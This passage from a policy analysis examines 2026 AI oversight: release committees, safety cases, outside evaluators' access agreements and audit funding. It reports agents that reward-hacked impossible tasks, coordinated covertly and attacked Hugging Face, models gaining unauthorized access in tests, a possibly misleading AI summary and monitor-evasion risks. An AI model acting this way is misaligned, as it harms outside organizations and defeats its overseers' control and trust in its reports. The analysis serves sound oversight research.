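| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's head of safety systems | From 28 September, with no end date announced | A lost upgrade | The same; a White House meeting the next day |

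The formal procedure leaves most of these decisions to management. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision. Management could therefore follow the procedure and stop a model's launch without the committee using its own power.

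The committee might still have mattered. Managers who expect it to refuse a model have a reason to withdraw the model first and take credit for caution. In that case the power to refuse would be working well without leaving any evidence. The committee could also have asked privately for a delay, as it had at least twice before. Or Jain's team might have persuaded Altman without the committee. The public evidence about GPT-6.1 fits all of these explanations, so it shouldn't raise confidence in the committee by much.

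One useful clue to a committee's power is who can end a pause. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and in September it said that training would resume "only when we are confident" of additional safeguards. If "we" means management, management can also change its mind. A committee that had ordered the pause would normally have to agree to lift it. Anyone assessing a pause should ask which person or body must approve the restart, which a company can disclose without revealing technical secrets.

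Management's restraint is still valuable, because a company that stops voluntarily avoids the delay and bitterness of a fight with its overseers. OpenAI's managers also acted on dangers that an outside body might have taken months to notice, and they gave some of the power to stop work to people closer to that work. Under the August rules, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert when the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. That rule makes stopping the default, which the committee's published terms don't clearly do.

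However, managers show restraint only as long as they want to. The 2026 holds came when lawmakers, journalists and customers were all watching for the next accident. Those holds are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if few outsiders were watching, a rival was ahead and only its own staff could see the danger.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has announced limits on its own work, with no known ruling by its Long-Term Benefit Trust behind them. ITPro reports that the company refused to release its Claude Mythos model publicly and offered it only to approved organizations, which could presumably still pay for it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations during tests. In August, it announced that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

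### Rules that the company sets in advance

A company can try to bind its future managers by writing down when they must stop. The rule may partly substitute for an independent body, because nobody has to find the courage to propose a halt when the danger appears. Employees can point to the text, and managers who ignore it have to explain why.

OpenAI's framework delayed its Astra model in August. The framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even one the company never plans to release. OpenAI applied this rule before it was certain that Astra had reached that level. The delay is the best public example of a written threshold slowing an OpenAI model.

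But the framework did not specify which safeguards were required. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model became Critical, but had not updated it since April 2025. OpenAI therefore designed Astra's safeguards while waiting to release the model, then judged for itself that they were good enough. A strict threshold is worth much less if the managers it binds can decide later how to satisfy it. They should set the passing standard before they know which model will need it and how much a delay would cost.

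Turning the promise into law can also weaken it. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain objects that the new document omits the earlier commitment to stop developing a Critical model, and that it mostly covers models used outside the company. OpenAI may just have wanted a document that matched its legal duties, but a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. The embarrassment of a public finding would probably matter more than the fine, since the maximum for one violation equals about thirteen minutes of OpenAI's revenue (arithmetic).

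Anthropic weakened a commitment of this kind in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties required safeguards to its models' capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for this exception is that if Anthropic stopped alone, a company with worse safeguards might get ahead. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals did also might not be credible, since investors and staff would press hard for an exemption just when the promise was due to take effect.

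But the exception covers the cases where a pledge is most needed. A company with a large lead can pause without losing much, and might do so even without a pledge. Managers are most tempted to take risks when the race is close, and the new policy no longer commits them to resist. "Significant lead" is also a matter of judgment, and rivals don't publish the abilities of their unreleased models, so each company could honestly conclude that it was too close to the others to stop.

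This argument seems right about the pledge as a safeguard against management, even if Anthropic is right about the effect of pausing alone. One possible fix is for several developers to promise to pause together under the same conditions, with someone outside all of them deciding when those conditions are met. Another is to keep the exception but let the Trust decide whether it applies.

### Safety cases before training

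In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to produce a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can be deadly have long used them. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

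The main claim in a safety case for a training run might be that the model can't harm anyone outside the company before training ends. The developer could argue that the training computers can't reach the internet, that monitors would detect any attempt to connect them, and that staff would stop the run in time. Evidence might include attacks on the network by hired testers and a drill in which staff respond to a false alarm. Writing this down can expose gaps. For example, until August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run in which a model used tools, and a careful reader of a safety case would have asked why.

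A case can also look stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5 percent chance of escaping its isolated environment and the monitors have a 20 percent chance of missing the escape. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 percent. But a model able to break out may also be able to deceive or disable the monitors. If it always could, the chance would be 5 percent. The case then depends on assuming the failures are independent, which a busy reader could easily overlook.

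In one respect, it is harder to argue that training is safe than that a release is safe, because testers don't yet have a finished model to examine. Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so the safety case has to rely more on containment, and it can become outdated during the run. A sensible rule would require a new case whenever the model passed certain tests, and would stop training until somebody accepted it.

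Under that rule, the lack of a decision would count as a refusal, which is the main attraction of safety cases for anyone designing a release committee. The rule would do little good if the managers who wanted to continue training also decided whether to accept the safety case. OpenAI could instead give that decision to its Safety and Security Committee, whose approval right might already cover it. The committee would then need its own staff who could find the weak assumption in a long technical argument and would not have to go back to working on the team that wrote it.

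## Set the terms for outside evaluators

A release committee without its own technical staff could ask outside specialists to look for weak assumptions in a safety case. A few small organizations already do this. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined METR in two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

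These evaluators have published findings that developers would probably have preferred to keep quiet. But they work by invitation, so they can't demand documents, order a delay, or report on what they weren't shown. Anyone relying on an evaluator's report should first read the agreement that gave the evaluator access.

### Why control of access works as a veto

A developer can decline an evaluator's visit, restrict what the evaluator sees, or not invite the evaluator back, all without having to dispute a finding.

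METR's record shows how much outside evaluation depends on the developer's consent. Its website lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which come from Chinese companies and which anyone can download. Without that consent, METR could test a closed American model as an ordinary customer once it was on sale, but it could not examine an unreleased model or the records of its training.

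The industry treats this discretion as normal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is sensible advice for planning a test, but it lets the developer decide when outsiders look and how closely.

An evaluator can also refuse, but with less effect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reports in *Scheming research* that it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model anyway in February 2026, though customers could see that one outside check was missing.

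Even an evaluator that takes no money and cares only about safety can be influenced by the hope of being invited back. Suppose a blunt report would do 5 more units of good than a softened one, and the evaluator expects four more visits, each worth 10 units. If bluntness raises the chance of losing those visits by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 8 units, so an evaluator trying to prevent the most harm will soften the report. It would be blunt only if the added risk were below 12.5 percentage points. A rule against conflicts of interest wouldn't catch this problem, because nobody in the example is greedy or dishonest.

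Some evaluators depend more than others on their relationships with developers. When a reader compared assessors to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning". He added that Redwood mostly avoids it, because losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. Losing them would do more harm to an organization that mainly studies developers from the inside.

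### What to look for in the agreement

The terms should settle scope first, because a developer that writes the questions can get a favorable report from an honest evaluator by asking only easy ones. The evaluator should be able to follow evidence beyond the original questions, or at least publish the questions that the developer refused.

Access to staff can matter as much as access to systems, because employees can explain what people left out of documents. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It also asked for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Privacy matters in interviews because an employee is unlikely to raise a complaint if a manager has to approve the meeting.

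A short visit also favors the developer. Evaluators need time to learn an unfamiliar system before they can tell which records are missing, so in a few days they will mostly examine what the developer has prepared.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but developers supply the access and computing power. *Brief independent investigation*, the report on the Hugging Face attack, valued the computing power OpenAI provided at about $400,000 in public prices, as a commenter noted on the report's LessWrong page.

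Nearly every agreement lets the developer redact information before publication. This is reasonable, since some details would help attackers or competitors. But the same fact can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence about a model's risks, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters. A good agreement therefore defines in advance what the developer may redact and forbids removing a finding because it is unfavorable.

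Evaluators also need the right to disclose that they had to leave something out. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a METR employee, Lucas Sato, listed the kinds of material METR had redacted, including some long extracts of the model's reasoning. He said none of it affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that later that year Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of that report, so METR could see exactly what other readers would miss.

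Without such a right, the public can't tell a harmless cut from a damaging one. Shlegeris calls turning private facts into a public conclusion "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean it as an insult. When an evaluator does this, readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

He also points out that an evaluator faces a dilemma when a developer withholds information. If the evaluator makes its best guess, a developer whose results are worse than that guess is better off hiding them. If it assumes the worst, the developer can dismiss it as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices, gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees then said they found the ratings less credible. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing its best guess next to a list of what it asked for and didn't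 get.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can exploit software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, and by 11 July hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

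OpenAI invited METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

They also concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and much less to steal answers. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents wanted the solutions. So the outsiders published a finding that differed from the company's early account on an important point.

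The access was generous in some ways. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the three researchers back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including the agents' raw reasoning, and let them use its models heavily for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent". Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gracious, but this group also described the limits on its work in detail.

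OpenAI set those limits, restricting the work mostly to events between 7 and 13 July and to seven questions about the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) listed what was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. OpenAI had disclosed that agents used unapproved message boards during training as early as May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't pursue either fact, so they could explain how the attack happened but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

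They also couldn't run experiments on the model behind about 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Because three people couldn't read that much material in six days, they relied on AI agents to analyze it, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that this method would fail if Sol were covertly cooperating with the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that Sol had deliberately understated those agents' misconduct, though one of its summaries was substantially misleading.

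The report came out on 26 August and ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen the 37-page account that OpenAI published the same day. Under their agreement, they could always describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't public. They could say whether any important redactions remained unexplained, and reported that none did. They changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

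One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the researchers again. That overstates the risk from redaction, since OpenAI could have hidden an important finding only if the three researchers had agreed to mislead their readers. The limits on scope probably protected OpenAI more. Another commenter thought METR should have withdrawn publicly once it became clear that the agents had begun coordinating before the period METR could examine. Withdrawing would have protested those limits, but it would have left the public with only OpenAI's version, without the evaluators' account of the agents' motives.

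### A 61-page report that OpenAI kept

METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, under terms described in a Reuters report carried by CNA. Each organization sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices they used had to stay in the building.

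The evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let many of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had cut. They said they expected more transparency in future.

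In this review the evaluators saw more of OpenAI's internal systems than in the Hugging Face investigation but could say less about them. That may have been a reasonable trade, because a full public report on gaps in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. But the evaluators could have disclosed how many passages OpenAI removed, and whether they concerned technical weaknesses or management, without helping an attacker.

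OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they hadn't checked. So although METR and Redwood helped OpenAI improve its security, the public had to take the company's word that the improvements worked. An agreement could provide for a return visit to test the repairs, which would cost little compared with the original review.

### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

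On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access to internal systems. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day, using the phrase "employee-like access".

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models do what people intend. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

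The table compares the agreements with an ordinary reading of "employee-like access". The details come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements as quoted by Mowshowitz, from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, and from Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.

| Term | What "employee-like access" suggests | The November agreements |
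|---|---|---|
| Scope | Following a problem wherever it leads | A defined subject for each assessor; METR sets its own priorities, but within one training run |
| Systems | The code, records and internal messages that safety staff use | Selected models, data and records; no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another |
| Staff | Talking to any colleague | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
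| Length of stay | Open-ended | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Choice of people | The evaluator picks its own team | OpenAI approves each team member in many cases |
| Publication | The pledge concerned access | Reports after redaction; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Disclosing redactions | The pledge concerned access | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
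| Checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety rules | Possible, with an employee's access | Not a subject of any of the four assessments, according to Mowshowitz |

On most of these terms, the agreements fall well short of the promise, but they are still a large improvement on the summer's arrangements. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days if all of them work full time. The three Hugging Face investigators had a calculated total of 18 working days.

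OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI described the rules in its announcement as a balance between deep access and security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. AI companies worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, and METR does work with several of them. But the fear of leaks doesn't explain why an assessor who has already seen unreleased models can't talk freely to the people who built them.

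OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that it and five other technology companies signed in September, which includes outside audits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presented this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign of retreat. He still welcomed the agreements as useful work by credible organizations.

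METR had asked for more in its alignment assessment proposal, published in October. It wanted a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, including an analysis of internal incidents, and ideally the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Nathan Calvin of Encode called the scope extremely narrow, though he thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step.

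Apollo's announcement shows what an assessor can win in negotiation. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it works badly for the testimony an evaluator most needs, which is whatever management would rather not confirm. To use such testimony, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only a few approved employees could have known, management may guess who talked. A safer rule would let two employees confirm the information separately, without Apollo naming either.

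Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

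### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the week before they went public on 8 October. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood.

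The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three researchers. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI believed they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said their misconduct went further than that.

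Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. All three researchers had recently publicly voiced alarm about AI, and they believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

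This evidence doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI's October statements didn't describe what the researchers had shared, and the researchers, who have an interest in clearing their names, say they were never told what it was. They may have broken a reasonable rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more harshly because they were outspoken.

Even if the dismissals were fair, they can make outside evaluations worse. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably share less than they permit, especially after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. The developer could reduce that fear by listing in the access agreement what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to discipline anyone who follows the list.

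The researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators. Korbak feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and it signed an agreement with METR the following month. Korbak still called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

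### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic moved faster and gave more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It generally excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

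METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. The team can't pass what it learns to other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. That rule addresses the fear of leaks without limiting whom the evaluators can talk to inside the company, so OpenAI could adopt it too.

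Anthropic didn't start from these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. METR may have had unusual leverage because Amodei had made a public promise and few other organizations could have helped him keep it.

Anthropic gives other outside evaluators weaker terms. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, which could reward a mild report as well as good work.

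Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially, and Faculty does not seem to meet that standard.

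Even the METR arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic's halt to outside cyber evaluations in August, though a response to security incidents, showed how quickly a developer can suspend access. The team's small size is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

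### Whether a finding has changed a release

In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI claims that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models. In most of the publicly documented examples, evaluators improved a product or a safeguard, which is valuable but different from stopping a launch.

In the best documented case, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits this kind of work with real improvements in security. But CAISI had early access mainly to learn how the system was built, and it did the later testing on the released product.

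The METR and Redwood review led to repairs in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says the Hugging Face investigation informed its analysis of the attack. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it cited the model's behavior and didn't publicly credit an outside evaluator. None of these cases shows that an outside finding blocked or delayed a release, though a developer might have delayed a model after a private warning without saying so.

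Timing is part of the explanation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed developers' most capable internal models. METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models launch. Studying internal models can catch dangers that exist long before a release, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but an evaluator on that schedule may have no findings to report in the week when a company decides whether to launch. The participating developers also approved which private facts METR could disclose.

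Some evaluators do get access at the right moment. In 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers, including METR and Apollo, both early versions and launch candidates of its o3 model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reports testers' findings in its system cards, the safety documents published with its models, "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

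The second phase of Transluce's work, if it goes ahead, would deal more directly with OpenAI's release decisions. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information about how test results affect those decisions. Transluce could then compare the warnings OpenAI received with how OpenAI responded, though it may not be able to publish the comparison.

An evaluator doesn't need the power to block a launch if a body with that power will wait for the evaluator's report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could refuse to approve a model until an evaluator confirms in writing that it received the agreed access and completed its tests. If Anthropic's board adopted the same rule, a refusal like Apollo's over Claude Opus 4.6 would hold up the launch. The rule would also give management a much stronger reason to choose an evaluator that rarely refuses.

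## Choose who selects and pays the auditor

Letting someone else choose the auditor would stop management from picking a lenient one, but who pays the auditor is a separate decision. If every developer paid a levy into a public fund but could still decide which auditor received its share, auditors would depend on developers as much as before, because a developer that disliked a report could move its share to another auditor.

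*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in American finance, health care, transport, environmental protection and other fields. It breaks independence down into who selects the auditor, who pays the auditor and how often the company has to change auditors. It also warns that the usual labels are unreliable, since a consultant may call its work a third-party audit even though the company hired it and can keep the results private.

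Nearly all the systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed had specific standards, such as the federal rules for organic food, and all of them gave auditors a way to see confidential information. AI audits often have neither, and this is the main difficulty in applying these lessons to them. Even a fully independent auditor can't do much with a vague standard. Raji and colleagues see this problem in audits of companies' environmental and social records, where certificates risk becoming "cheap talk" because nobody has settled what the auditor is checking.

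### Let the developer hire

Developers now choose who does most of the outside evaluation of their AI. A developer can quickly find people it trusts with its secrets, and it has a good idea of who is competent. A public official might take months to choose and choose worse.

The disadvantage, as in earlier auditing history, is that auditors have a reason to please the developers they assess. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Since METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, this pressure must come from wanting to be invited back.

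*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper audits and a scale for how much readers can trust them. At AI Assurance Level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor mostly examines particular systems and relies heavily on what the company tells it. At Level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole company, including how managers make safety decisions. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

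Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for advanced developers in general and Level 2 soon for the leading ones. They say Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. So for now, a clean report can't rule out that the developer fooled the auditor, and honest auditors should say so.

They want to protect auditors from pressure through disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

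The strongest objection to this plan is that developers have little reason to volunteer for it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that big business customers might demand audits before buying, and that insurers or investors might demand them too. Auditors would then have to satisfy these groups as well as the developer, much as accountants have to satisfy investors. However, a customer can insist on an audit only if it is willing to go without the model, so this pressure will be weakest on the developers with the most market power.

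Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI, Brundage's institute, gets funding from the AI Underwriting Company, charities, and some current and former employees of AI developers. These interests are a reason to check the details of any proposal about who should be eligible to perform audits, though they don't undermine the case for audits.

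### Let the developer choose from a licensed list

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has developed the idea of regulatory markets, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the reasoning for this approach before criticising it. Legislators understand advanced models less well than developers do, and statutory rules can't keep up with the technology. Private specialists can change their tests as soon as a new danger appears.

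The nonprofit Fathom has turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. It calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). In the spring of 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot with up to five IVOs. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

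The strongest objection is that developers would choose the most lenient verifier on the list. Suppose Connecticut licenses five, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of approving a certain weak safety plan. If the verifier were picked at random, the plan would have a 20 percent chance of approval. But a developer that knew the verifiers well could raise that to 67 percent, the chance that at least one of the five would approve it. Licensing more verifiers would raise the chance further, even if all of them were honest.

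Hadfield's answer is that the government holds the private regulators to account and can take away their licenses. This could work well for harms that happen often enough to count. If one private regulator's clients leaked customer data three times as often as the others' clients, the government would notice. It would work much less well for a disaster that might happen once in twenty years, because every private regulator would have a clean record on it until it happened.

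A Fathom representative writing in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares verification to an "independent crash test" of the product, as distinct from an audit of whether a company kept its promises. The distinction is useful because a developer can follow a weak safety plan perfectly. But the comparison also counts against letting developers choose their auditor, since the best-known crash ratings in the United States come from a federal agency and an institute funded by car insurers, neither of which the carmaker chooses.

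### Let a public body assign

The Gujarat reform that sharply reduced false pollution reports included assigning auditors at random, and California may try something similar. In November 2026, a panel of four experts, including Hadfield, advised Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and use (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). According to CalMatters, the panel also wanted the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

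Assignment addresses the problem Saurous described, because a developer can't punish an auditor by hiring someone else. Since the developer can't dismiss the auditor, the auditor can also wait for a missing document, which one on a short contract may not have time to do.

Developers would reasonably object to revealing their most valuable secrets to people they hadn't vetted, some of whom might work for a competitor next year. The public body could address this without giving developers a veto. It could let them challenge an auditor for a listed reason, such as recent work for a rival, and then make the decision itself. If a developer challenged three auditors in a row, that would be worth publishing.

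If an official assigns auditors to developers, the pressure moves to that official. A governor who wants to keep a developer in the state could appoint someone who favors lenient auditors, and the public might never notice. Random selection would reduce the official's discretion if enough firms qualified.

### Pay from a levy

If a levy on developers funds the audits, an auditor's income doesn't depend on what the developer thinks of the auditor's work. Lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year. A 0.1 percent levy on those two companies alone would raise $108 million a year, enough to spend $18 million auditing each of six developers.

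If the levy were based on current revenue, an auditor's finding that held back an important model would reduce both the developer's revenue and the fund that paid the auditors. Basing each year's levy on the previous year's revenue would mostly solve this. The fund would also need a reserve in case a developer challenged the levy in court and stopped paying.

California's panel proposed a surcharge on what AI companies pay their auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge wouldn't make any auditor more independent, and it would make auditing slightly more expensive. A developer that bought a more thorough audit would pay more tax.

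The best argument against a levy is that an auditor with a guaranteed income has less reason to do good work. Developers who pay for an audit will at least complain if the auditor is slow or incompetent. Gujarat's rechecks and accuracy bonuses dealt with this problem, but accuracy bonuses only work when someone knows the correct answer, and nobody does for many AI risks.

### Make an insurer bear the loss

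An insurer pays if it misses a fault, which gives it a reason to look that no auditor has. AI Frontiers argues that governments should require developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premiums, but an insurer that went easy on a dangerous client to win its business would be risking its own money.

Insurers can also have better incentives than the companies they cover. The Institute for Law & AI compares AI safety to making a house fire-resistant, which protects the neighbors too. Suppose a fireproof roof costs $100 and prevents $60 of expected damage to the house and $90 to the houses around it. The owner won't buy the roof, but an insurer covering the whole street would pay for it to avoid $150 in expected claims. Similarly, an insurer that covered both OpenAI and Hugging Face would have had a reason to prevent an attack by one on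 the other.

Critics doubt that insurers can do the checking. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to charge for risk but not to verify that customers were reducing it. This objection applies more strongly to the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI than to the few companies that build the most advanced models. A law that required insurance could also require those few companies to open their records to the insurer.

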